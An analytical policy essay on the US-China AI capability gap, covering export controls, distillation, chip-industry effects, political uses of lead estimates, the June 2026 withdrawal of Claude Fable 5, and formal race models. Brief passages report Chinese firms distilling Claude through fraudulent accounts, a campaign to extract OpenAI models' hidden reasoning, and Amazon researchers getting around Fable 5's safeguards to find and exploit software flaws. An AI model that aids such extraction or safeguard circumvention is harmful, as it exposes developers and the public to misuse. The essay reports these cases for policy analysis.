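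The controls may account for only part of the lead, because China might have less compute than the US even without them. According to the spending figures Chan gave Congress, American technology giants invest about nine times as much per company as Alibaba. If the compute ratio without controls were also nine, the formula would give a lead of about ten months, and the controls would account for less than three of the 13 months. If the ratio without controls were two, the controls would account for nearly ten. But spending also depends on the controls, since Alibaba might invest far more if it could buy the best chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said money had never been the company's problem and "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

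### How far the estimate can be trusted

The compute ratio is uncertain. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Under the formula, that range would mean a lead of 11 to 22 months. Some figures also compare countries while others compare laboratories, which matters if one country spreads its chips over many more companies.

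IFP's figures also differ from the ones in ChinaTalk. An August 2026 IFP report on slowing AI research puts US compute at ten times China's and the US lead at about eight months. Countering distillation could lengthen the lead by about seven months, "per a US industry estimate". The lead without distillation would then be 15 months, or 4.5 months per doubling of the compute advantage instead of 3.25. But IFP also expects that raising the advantage from ten times to well over 100 times would add only "several months", whereas either rate would add at least 11. The effect of compute may well shrink as the ratio grows. Either way, officials can't assume 3.25 months per doubling for every new rule.

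The rate should also change with the speed of American progress. If American laboratories improve faster, the same compute advantage amounts to a lead of fewer months, so the gap could shrink even if the controls keep just as many chips out of China.

The gap also depends on talent and ideas. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories use their chips better, citing an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that laboratories with little compute have no particular reason to find better methods faster than those with a lot. But ideas spread, which helps laboratories that are behind. Epoch AI describes researchers changing employers, gossiping, and reconstructing methods from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of proteins, within seven months of its release.

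These other channels weaken the apparent agreement between IFP's estimate and Epoch's measurement. Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation from a 13-month compute lead already gives about the observed gap, without counting the spread of ideas, cheaper data or theft. Since those also narrow the gap, either compute alone would give a lead of more than 13 months or distillation recovers less than 6.5, and we can't tell which from a single observed gap. ChinaTalk prefers the wider term "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader, and thinks it's worth somewhat more than distillation alone. For example, a Chinese laboratory can wait a few months and buy training data for much less than American companies paid.

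The effect of distillation also can't simply be separated from the effect of compute. IFP writes that a small model learns less from a large American model than a big one would, so a lab needs its own chips to benefit from copying. McGuire argues that distillation replaces only part of the training process, and that Chinese companies still need compute for the rest and for serving customers. He concludes that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, while Elbaum thinks it undermines them. McGuire's argument is better as long as copying needs a lot of compute, but Elbaum's fits better if copying comes to need little.

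### The evidence on distillation

Most of the figures on distillation come from American companies, which have strong reasons to complain about it. In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of them. By September, Anthropic was claiming more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

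OpenAI reported a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the work a model does before it answers, through 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. It said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign. But it also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and that it didn't know whether one group was behind them all, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Moonshot has denied that it created Kimi K3 by distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have recast as theft and a threat to national security. The technique is common, but the American complaint is about copying without permission.

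Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the companies. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) found Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how distillation takes place, including unauthorised distillation. According to McGuire, K3 often identifies itself as Claude and has linguistic similarities to Claude Fable. A model might pick up the name Claude from ordinary web pages, though, which makes the self-identification weaker evidence. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models, which suggests that some had been tempted to. A Chinese outlet reported that he imposed the ban because he feared copying Claude would at best close the gap and never let ByteDance overtake.

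Chinese companies therefore very likely distil American models on a large scale, but it is much less clear how many months they gain by doing so. We can't tell from message counts, partly because not every message becomes training data. For example, Anthropic says that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in one ten-day period. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions on AI models.

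Distillation can greatly improve a small model. When DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. IFP used DeepSeek's experiments like this one in its estimate, but they show how much a weak model learns from a strong one, which may be a poor guide to how much a large Chinese model gains from a slightly better American one. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that without distillation China's lag, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double. That would mean distillation shortens the lag by at most six months, a little less than IFP estimates.

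The companies' new defences may provide a better test. Anthropic says its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and it might give up 5% to 7% of its revenue as a result. In an internal OpenAI test, attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time from its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If these figures and IFP's estimate are right, the gap should grow by several months over the next year or so. But Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its defences, and Chinese laboratories can still see the answers and code that a model writes. The US also tightened its rules on chip rental in the same autumn, so if the gap grows, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

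### Effects on China's chip industry

The most serious objection to the controls is that they may help China build the industry they are supposed to hold back. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, an advisory firm whose clients include multinational companies, has argued this for years. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers generally preferred foreign tools and had little reason to help domestic toolmakers improve. Once they could no longer count on American suppliers, they had to work with Chinese ones.

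Allen accepts part of this. In April 2018 the US cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, and he thinks the shock greatly strengthened Beijing's determination to make its own chips. A year later the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, drawn from its own staff and its suppliers', working full-time on replacing American technology. YMTC feared US controls, but no significant ones applied to it at the time. This supports Triolo's account of Chinese motives, but it suggests that repealing the controls now would not persuade Chinese companies to trust American suppliers again.

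A country can want an independent industry and fail to build one, but Allen points to solar cells and electric cars, where China came to lead the world without comparable American controls. Feith adds drones, batteries and high-speed rail. These examples show that China's industries can catch up without export controls to spur them on, though controls may still have spurred on its chip industry. Allen says there is no simple relationship between controls and Chinese progress.

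Huawei's history is stronger evidence because its position can be compared before and after the controls. In 2019 Huawei launched an AI chip that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made with its 7-nanometre process, then among the most advanced in the world. Nvidia didn't sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020. That same year, US controls temporarily cut Huawei's chips off from TSMC. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2018 but was blocked from receiving it, and has been stuck at 7 nanometres for years. Feith cites estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei is likely to make only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing power as the US in 2026.

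The US has a large lead in chips, and the controls very probably contributed to it. By Sullivan's aim this is a partial success, even if the gap in models stays at half a year. The lead may not last. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects chips to favour the US if AI begins to improve itself rapidly in 2027 or 2028, but says China would be in a strong position if that happens only in the 2030s. That timing could determine whether it is wise to impose a control that delays Chinese chipmaking by eight years but then leaves China with an independent industry.

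Chip scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more inventive. Two researchers whose work CSET summarises think export controls pushed DeepSeek towards better memory management and synthetic data. American companies can read about these methods and use them with far more chips, so they may gain at least as much as China does.

### Lost sales

Huang says Nvidia has lost its Chinese market because of the controls, and he wants Chinese developers to keep using American technology. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in selling to China, but there is some evidence that Chinese developers are moving away from American technology. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is adopting Huawei's chips and moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA platform to a Huawei alternative. Developers who make that move may not return to Nvidia.

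Feith replies that the US should want its companies to win markets outside China and shouldn't count market share inside it. He argues that selling more chips to China would help Chinese companies export their own AI. Allen doubts that sales would make China much more loyal to US suppliers. He compares them to selling China nuclear submarines, which it would buy and take apart while still funding its own shipyards. The comparison is loose, since a country doesn't build an industry of software developers around submarines, but China's refusal of the H200 also supports his doubt. The chip is better than anything China can make at scale, and Beijing apparently turned it down to protect domestic suppliers.

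American companies have also had no trouble finding other buyers. Amazon says it won't have enough computing power to meet customer demand in 2026 or 2027, so a chip that doesn't go to China will usually go to someone else. This argument depends on the shortage continuing. The argument already looks weaker in parts of Asia, where tighter rental rules in autumn 2026 left data centres with spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg.

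### Better tests than model scores

The spare capacity is more useful evidence about the rental rules than any Chinese model's score from the same months, because it appeared soon after the change and where one would expect it. Rental prices could help show what caused it. If prices fall in Malaysia while holding steady in Europe and America, Chinese customers have probably lost access. If prices also fall elsewhere, demand may simply be weak. If Nvidia chips consistently cost more inside China than outside, that would suggest the controls are keeping them scarce there.

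Counts of chips test the controls even more directly, because the controls are meant to keep chips out of China. 80,000 Hours reports that Malaysia began to require export permits after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. That is a quick and large effect, although smugglers may have moved to other routes. In the same article, 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027, which shows that China depends heavily on American chips and that many still get through.

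IFP's two ratios show the combined effect of the leaks. The US and its allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the US has only about ten times as much to use. IFP blames approved sales, smuggling, Chinese orders at foreign chip factories and rental. By the 3.25-month rule, the difference is worth seven to 11 months, at least as much as distillation. The ratios would differ somewhat even without leaks, because one compares a year's production and the other compares the stock of chips each country has built up. But if a new export control works, the ratio of usable compute should rise towards the ratio of production, and officials can check this long before the next generation of models appears.

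Chip shortages inside Chinese companies are another kind of evidence on whether export controls work, and an official who looked only at leaderboards would miss them. Running a model for millions of customers takes chips every day, however cleverly it was trained. In July 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 went to the top of leaderboards, and within days the company apologised for the model's slowness. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model to avoid similar trouble. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* concluded that the restrictions had their greatest effect on running models.

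Release delays are a slower and more ambiguous sign of whether export controls work. Z.ai has reportedly pushed back its next releases because it has less access to advanced chips. But a company may also delay a model because it tested poorly, and blame export controls because that is less embarrassing. Delays are better evidence when several companies that depended on rented chips slow down together while those with their own chips do not.

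None of these indicators is precise, and estimates of smuggling differ more than fivefold. But they change within weeks or months of a new rule, and they measure what the rule restricts. Before a rule takes effect, the Commerce Department could record a forecast of how far Chinese rentals or server imports will fall, then compare it with what happens. It could also forecast the effect on the capability gap, but it would have to wait a year or more to check that forecast, and then separate the rule's effect from those of distillation and faster American progress.

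## What has the gap been used to justify inside the United States?

The US lead in AI has been used to justify export controls on China. Inside the US, officials and companies have cited it to argue for public spending on AI and for fewer rules. Fear of China was also behind a June 2026 order that took two of the best American models off the market for nearly three weeks.

### Public spending

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI the top recommendation of its annual report. Under the proposal, leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multiyear government contracts, and suppliers would have to serve the project ahead of other customers. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces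 and has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion.

A crash programme makes most sense if China has one too, but we can't tell from the capability gap whether it does. A country might trail by a few months because it is racing towards AGI or copying cheaply while it pursues something else. A government drive to pool China's computing power would be better evidence of a crash programme, and Transformer found no sign of one. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, so the Commission's worry has some basis, but their companies have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by the time it went public, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

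People who stood to profit made similar appeals. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI war". Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US. Scale AI had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund is worth over $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

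For most of this spending, a gap estimate adds little. The four American technology giants planned their $650 billion of spending for 2026 because they expect customers to pay for the capacity, and they would probably have planned much the same if China had been two months further behind. For public money, officials need to know how much an extra dollar would lengthen the lead. The Institute for Progress's figures on compute imply a rough answer:

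added lead = 3.25 months × log₂(new US compute ÷ old US compute)

If the government added $65 billion a year to the four companies' spending and American compute grew by a tenth as a result, the US lead would grow by about two weeks. Spending the Pentagon's entire AI budget request for 2024, $1.8 billion, on the same things would add less than ten hours. The real effect could be smaller, because data centres take years to build and each doubling of compute may help less than the last. So subsidising what companies already buy looks like a poor way to stay ahead.

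Public money could achieve more where companies have little reason to spend, such as on repairing small hospitals' software, or where they can't buy what they need, such as a faster grid connection. China's rapid growth in generating capacity is a better argument for building power stations than any model's test score. The gap in a particular skill can also help the government decide how soon to act. If Chinese models are about four months behind in hacking, a software repair programme that takes three years to start will be too late.

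The comparison with China may have changed the terms of federal support more than the amount of construction. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, wrote in 2025 that the Biden administration had attached a few conditions to its support for the industry, such as using renewable energy and meeting security requirements, and that Trump had rolled them back. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan and tied every proposal to beating China. One proposal was to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. That might well help American models, but the size of the current US lead doesn't show how much it would help or whether authors should bear the cost.

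### "Every month counts"

David Sacks linked the US lead to regulation in June 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser. He said China was "maybe" three to six months behind and warned that excessive regulation could damage American innovation (Alper, 2025). The Senate was then considering a plan to deny states money from a $500 million broadband programme if they enforced their own AI laws over the next ten years, according to CIO Dive. Senators voted 99 to 1 to drop the plan that July, but in December Trump signed an executive order to weaken state AI laws, on the grounds that American dominance required companies "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026).

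On 8 June 2026, after leaving that post, Sacks estimated a longer US lead than before but repeated his warning. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said in an interview, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He thought that an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could make the US lose the race. Less than six weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Sacks cited it as another reason for a hands-off approach, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

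Sacks's investments in AI companies, which also include Palantir, would gain from lighter rules. His figure for 2026 was still sound, since CAISI's May and July estimates both fell within his range. His conclusion is harder to defend, because he drew the same one whether he thought the lead was three months or nine. He could reply that both leads are short, and that he would accept more rules if the US were years ahead. He would then need to show that the rules he opposes would shorten the lead by months, and in the interview he gave no estimate for any of them.

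The time a company must wait before releasing a model is a rough measure of how much regulation slows it down. California's law of September 2025 makes the largest developers publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but it doesn't make them wait for approval. The federal review that Trump introduced in June 2026 is voluntary. Cameron Kerry, a Brookings fellow and former acting commerce secretary who argues for stronger rules, says that negotiations had cut it from 90 days to 30 (*The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, 2026). By comparison, the FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months.

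| Rule | Wait before release | Share of a lead of six to nine months |
|---|---|---|
| California's 2025 law | None | 0% |
| Federal review, as agreed | 30 days | 11–17% |
| Federal review, as first proposed | 90 days | 33–50% |
| Review as slow as an ordinary drug's | About 10 months | More than all of it |

Sacks is therefore right that a drug-style agency could use up the whole lead, if the lead means how much earlier the public gets American models. The other rules would shorten it much less, and probably by less than the table shows. Government testers can work while the company runs its own tests in the weeks before a launch. A company can also keep working on its next model while a finished one is under review, so if every model waits 30 days, the lead shrinks by 30 days in total, however many models are reviewed. The loss could grow over time only if late releases deprived companies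 of revenue or experience they need for their next model.

Testing also uses compute, and by the formula above, a rule that made American companies devote 5% of theirs to tests would shorten their lead by about a week. Lawyers' and engineers' time is harder to convert into months of lead, and complying with many different state laws would take more of it. This is Sacks's best argument for a single federal rulebook, but it has little to do with China. Duplicated paperwork would be wasteful even if China had no AI industry, and one strict federal law could take more time to comply with than several mild state ones.

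Chinese companies face regulation too, although some opponents of US regulation assume they don't. The AI Now Institute pointed out in 2023 that China had passed data-protection laws and taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. American regulation also doesn't explain why Kimi K3 came so close to US models, because the US had hardly any binding federal rules for frontier models in the 18 months before K3's release.

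Sacks makes a better argument from the gap in another interview, Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. He says American laboratories are not "the real issue", because Chinese models will have advanced hacking skills within about six months. A rule that binds only American companies can delay this danger but not prevent it. The delay could still be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix their software.

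### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, four days after Sacks said that every month counted, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, was for selected partners to use in defending their software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

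The department did not publish its reasons, but several accounts of them have come out. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned in the letter, which Reuters obtained, that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Anthropic says the order came after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests a further motive, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. That report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

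The legal basis was unusual too. The letter imposed a kind of licence requirement that the department often uses to stop chip shipments to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented, and noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic after their dispute over military use. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets an answer. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that none had needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

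None of the reported grounds depends on how many months China trails. Whether the gap should have mattered depends on the purpose of such orders. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026), a lobbyist who specialises in AI, contrasts two approaches. Under the first, a government restricts a model only if it lets adversaries do something they couldn't already do with other models. Under the second, an absolute threshold, it restricts any model with a dangerous ability, regardless of who else has such a model.

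If the order was meant to deny China a new capability, it probably failed, because there was probably no gap between US and Chinese models on the task that caused the alarm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a clear interest in this result because it wanted its products back on sale, but Hoefer mentions a security researcher who saw Amazon's work and thought it was ordinary defensive research.

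Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the threshold approach, which is that a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. Officials may have worried less about the few flaws in Amazon's report than about what someone could do with the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. The US did have a lead in that ability, but probably a short one, since only nine weeks after the order Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it said partly matched Mythos 5. Keeping such a model from foreigners might gain a few months, which would most help defenders who have the model.

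The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. On 26 June the government let around 100 American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure use it again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to the older Mythos Preview. At the end of June Anthropic was still asking the government to let its foreign partners use Mythos 5.

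The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so American programmers are still somewhat worse off. In late June, the government also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, according to Lowyat.NET's *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*.

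### Allies and copying

America's allies reacted angrily. The Edge Singapore reported that Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed that the US government saw Europe "as an enemy", and that the French presidential candidate Gabriel Attal declared that an "AI war" had begun. The anger crossed party lines. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists the far-right politicians Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders alongside Attal among those who called for Europe to have its own AI.

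Kerry expects the damage to last because he has seen something similar before. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people elsewhere. European customers looked for alternatives to American companies, and the European Union's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending data to the US, despite American reforms. Politicians risk little by making angry statements, though, and the EU had announced a €20 billion plan for its own AI computing centres in 2025, well before the order, so the order probably strengthened an existing movement. This works against the Trump administration's plan to get other countries to adopt American AI.

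If the purpose was to stop China from copying the models, a ban by nationality was poorly suited to it. If distillers use fraudulent accounts, as Anthropic says, they can also lie about their nationality. The companies' own defences involve looking for suspicious patterns of use, so most customers can keep their access. Anthropic may lose revenue from these defences, and hiding a model's reasoning from copiers also hides it from honest users who want to check an answer. Still, the case for these defences is stronger than the case for the June order, because they target copying, which plausibly shortens the American lead by months.

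### Companies that cite China

Transformer and AI Now both conclude that companies have promoted the race with China to serve their own interests. Much of their evidence dates from before anyone regularly measured the gap. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing. If senators asked about breaking up Facebook, he was ready to answer that this "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that a set of antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former defence officials made the same argument in a letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race in arguing against a federal privacy bill.

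Later campaigns were about AI itself. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests before powerful models were released, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about the AI race with China. That August Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". AI Now argues that over these years companies went from citing China mainly to resist regulation to citing it also to ask for subsidies and investment.

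People who stand to gain from a claim can still be right, and Transformer accepts that some of the people making these claims sincerely believe them. Discounting everyone with a stake in the outcome would also leave few people in the debate. Nvidia would gain from looser chip controls and Anthropic from tighter ones, and both say they are protecting the American lead.

Independent tests can check a company's figure for the gap, as CAISI's did for Sacks's. Campaigners also needed evidence that the gap justified the policy they wanted, and they rarely supplied it. Andreessen Horowitz warned on its website that SB 1047 would hand China the lead. Experts commonly thought at the time that the US was years ahead, so the warning could be true only if safety tests would have delayed American models by years.

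## Does acting on the gap make both countries develop AI faster?

Some critics say that when the US acts on the gap, it provokes China, and both countries then develop AI faster and less carefully than either would have chosen. In their account, a published estimate shows China close behind, and American officials, afraid of losing, spend more on AI and drop rules that might slow it down. Chinese officials see this, fear that they will fall behind for good, and push their own companies harder. The next Chinese model comes out closer to the American frontier, which seems to prove that the Americans were right to worry.

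*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) described most of this loop five months before DeepSeek released R1. Werner's examples of Chinese reactions include limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, and a $47.5 billion state fund for the chip industry. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the US, possibly even in the Taiwan Strait. In both accounts, though, China is reacting to export controls, not benchmark scores. Beijing can ignore an American estimate of the gap much more easily than a ban on buying chips.

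Political scientists call such a spiral a security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, but its rival can't be sure the weapons are only for defence, so it arms too, and both end up less safe. AI fits this pattern well because the same model can find software flaws to repair or to attack. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race creates the dilemma instead of just describing it. They call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

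In a security dilemma, both sides mainly want to be safe. The White House made that harder to believe by declaring that it was racing for "global dominance". Transformer reports that Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the declaration came out, and that a Chinese participant there said it made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety rules.

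Critics disagree about how much of the race is imaginary. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) assessed the risks of both race talk and an actual race, but accepted that the talk partly reflected real events, such as China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become blunter. He calls the race towards a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that the winner could dominate everyone else) a "dangerous fiction" that might become self-fulfilling. Transformer quotes him approvingly, but its essay draws on a paper he co-wrote, so it isn't an independent endorsement.

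Arbel and Tokson add that the US can speed up China's AI development without frightening anyone, because AI developers learn from each other's work. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built small versions of R1 on Meta's open Llama models, and Meta then reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had done so well. Suppose a Chinese laboratory always needs six months to reproduce an American advance. If an American company releases a model in January instead of April, the Chinese version arrives in July instead of October. The American lead is still six months, but everyone who has to prepare for the Chinese model has three fewer months to do so.

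### A race in which safety costs speed

Whether a small lead makes a race more dangerous is partly a mathematical question. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the AI. Its safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended, so if the winner's safety level is 0.2, there is an 80% chance of disaster. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

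Now suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. If the follower stays behind, it can expect a payoff of the leader's safety × (1 − enmity). To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below the leader's safety minus the lead, and that number becomes its payoff. The two payoffs are equal when

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

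with a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

In this model, someone who fears a reckless race has a good reason to want the leader further ahead. Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety. But halving the enmity has the same effect, so a policy that increases both the lead and the enmity, as chip controls might, could lower the leader's safety. If new controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Nobody has measured enmity between the US and China on this scale, so we can't use the formula to determine whether the real controls made AI safer. On the model's assumptions, they did so only if they increased the lead by a larger proportion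 than the enmity.

The formula measures the lead relative to how much full safety would slow the leader down, so it isn't a number of months either. A six-month lead is large if making a model safe takes a month, and small if it takes five years.

### When knowing the gap is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas imply for two teams.

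| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when neither team knows its own strength or its rival's. Compared with teams that know only their own strength, teams that also know their rival's face a higher risk in the first and third rows but a lower one in the last. When teams know only their own strength, weak teams cut corners and strong ones are careful, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both teams' strengths are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close behind, but a leader that is far ahead has no need to hurry.

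These results assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−decisiveness × difference in scores))

A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so both states stay careful. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighed the danger of discovering a narrow one.

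The case against publishing the gap depends on how much a small lead matters. People who believe that the first country to build superintelligence wins everything have the most reason to worry about publication, yet many of them cite the gap most often. Those who think no country can win the AI race for good have less reason to worry. A Lowy Institute commentary takes the second view, arguing that Chinese laboratories would probably build superintelligence soon after American ones did, just as the US failed to keep the atomic bomb to itself.

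A large lead may not be safe when enmity is very high. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of such races, finds that a moderately hostile trailing state uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. This may be because a state that is far behind and dreads losing has little to gain from caution.

### A race between volunteers

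States and companies may not behave like the players in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by pairing up 338 participants, who chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round of a game. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned the player more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied the race would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

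The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The results behind the paper's title come from a later exploratory analysis. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when their opponent had just chosen it.

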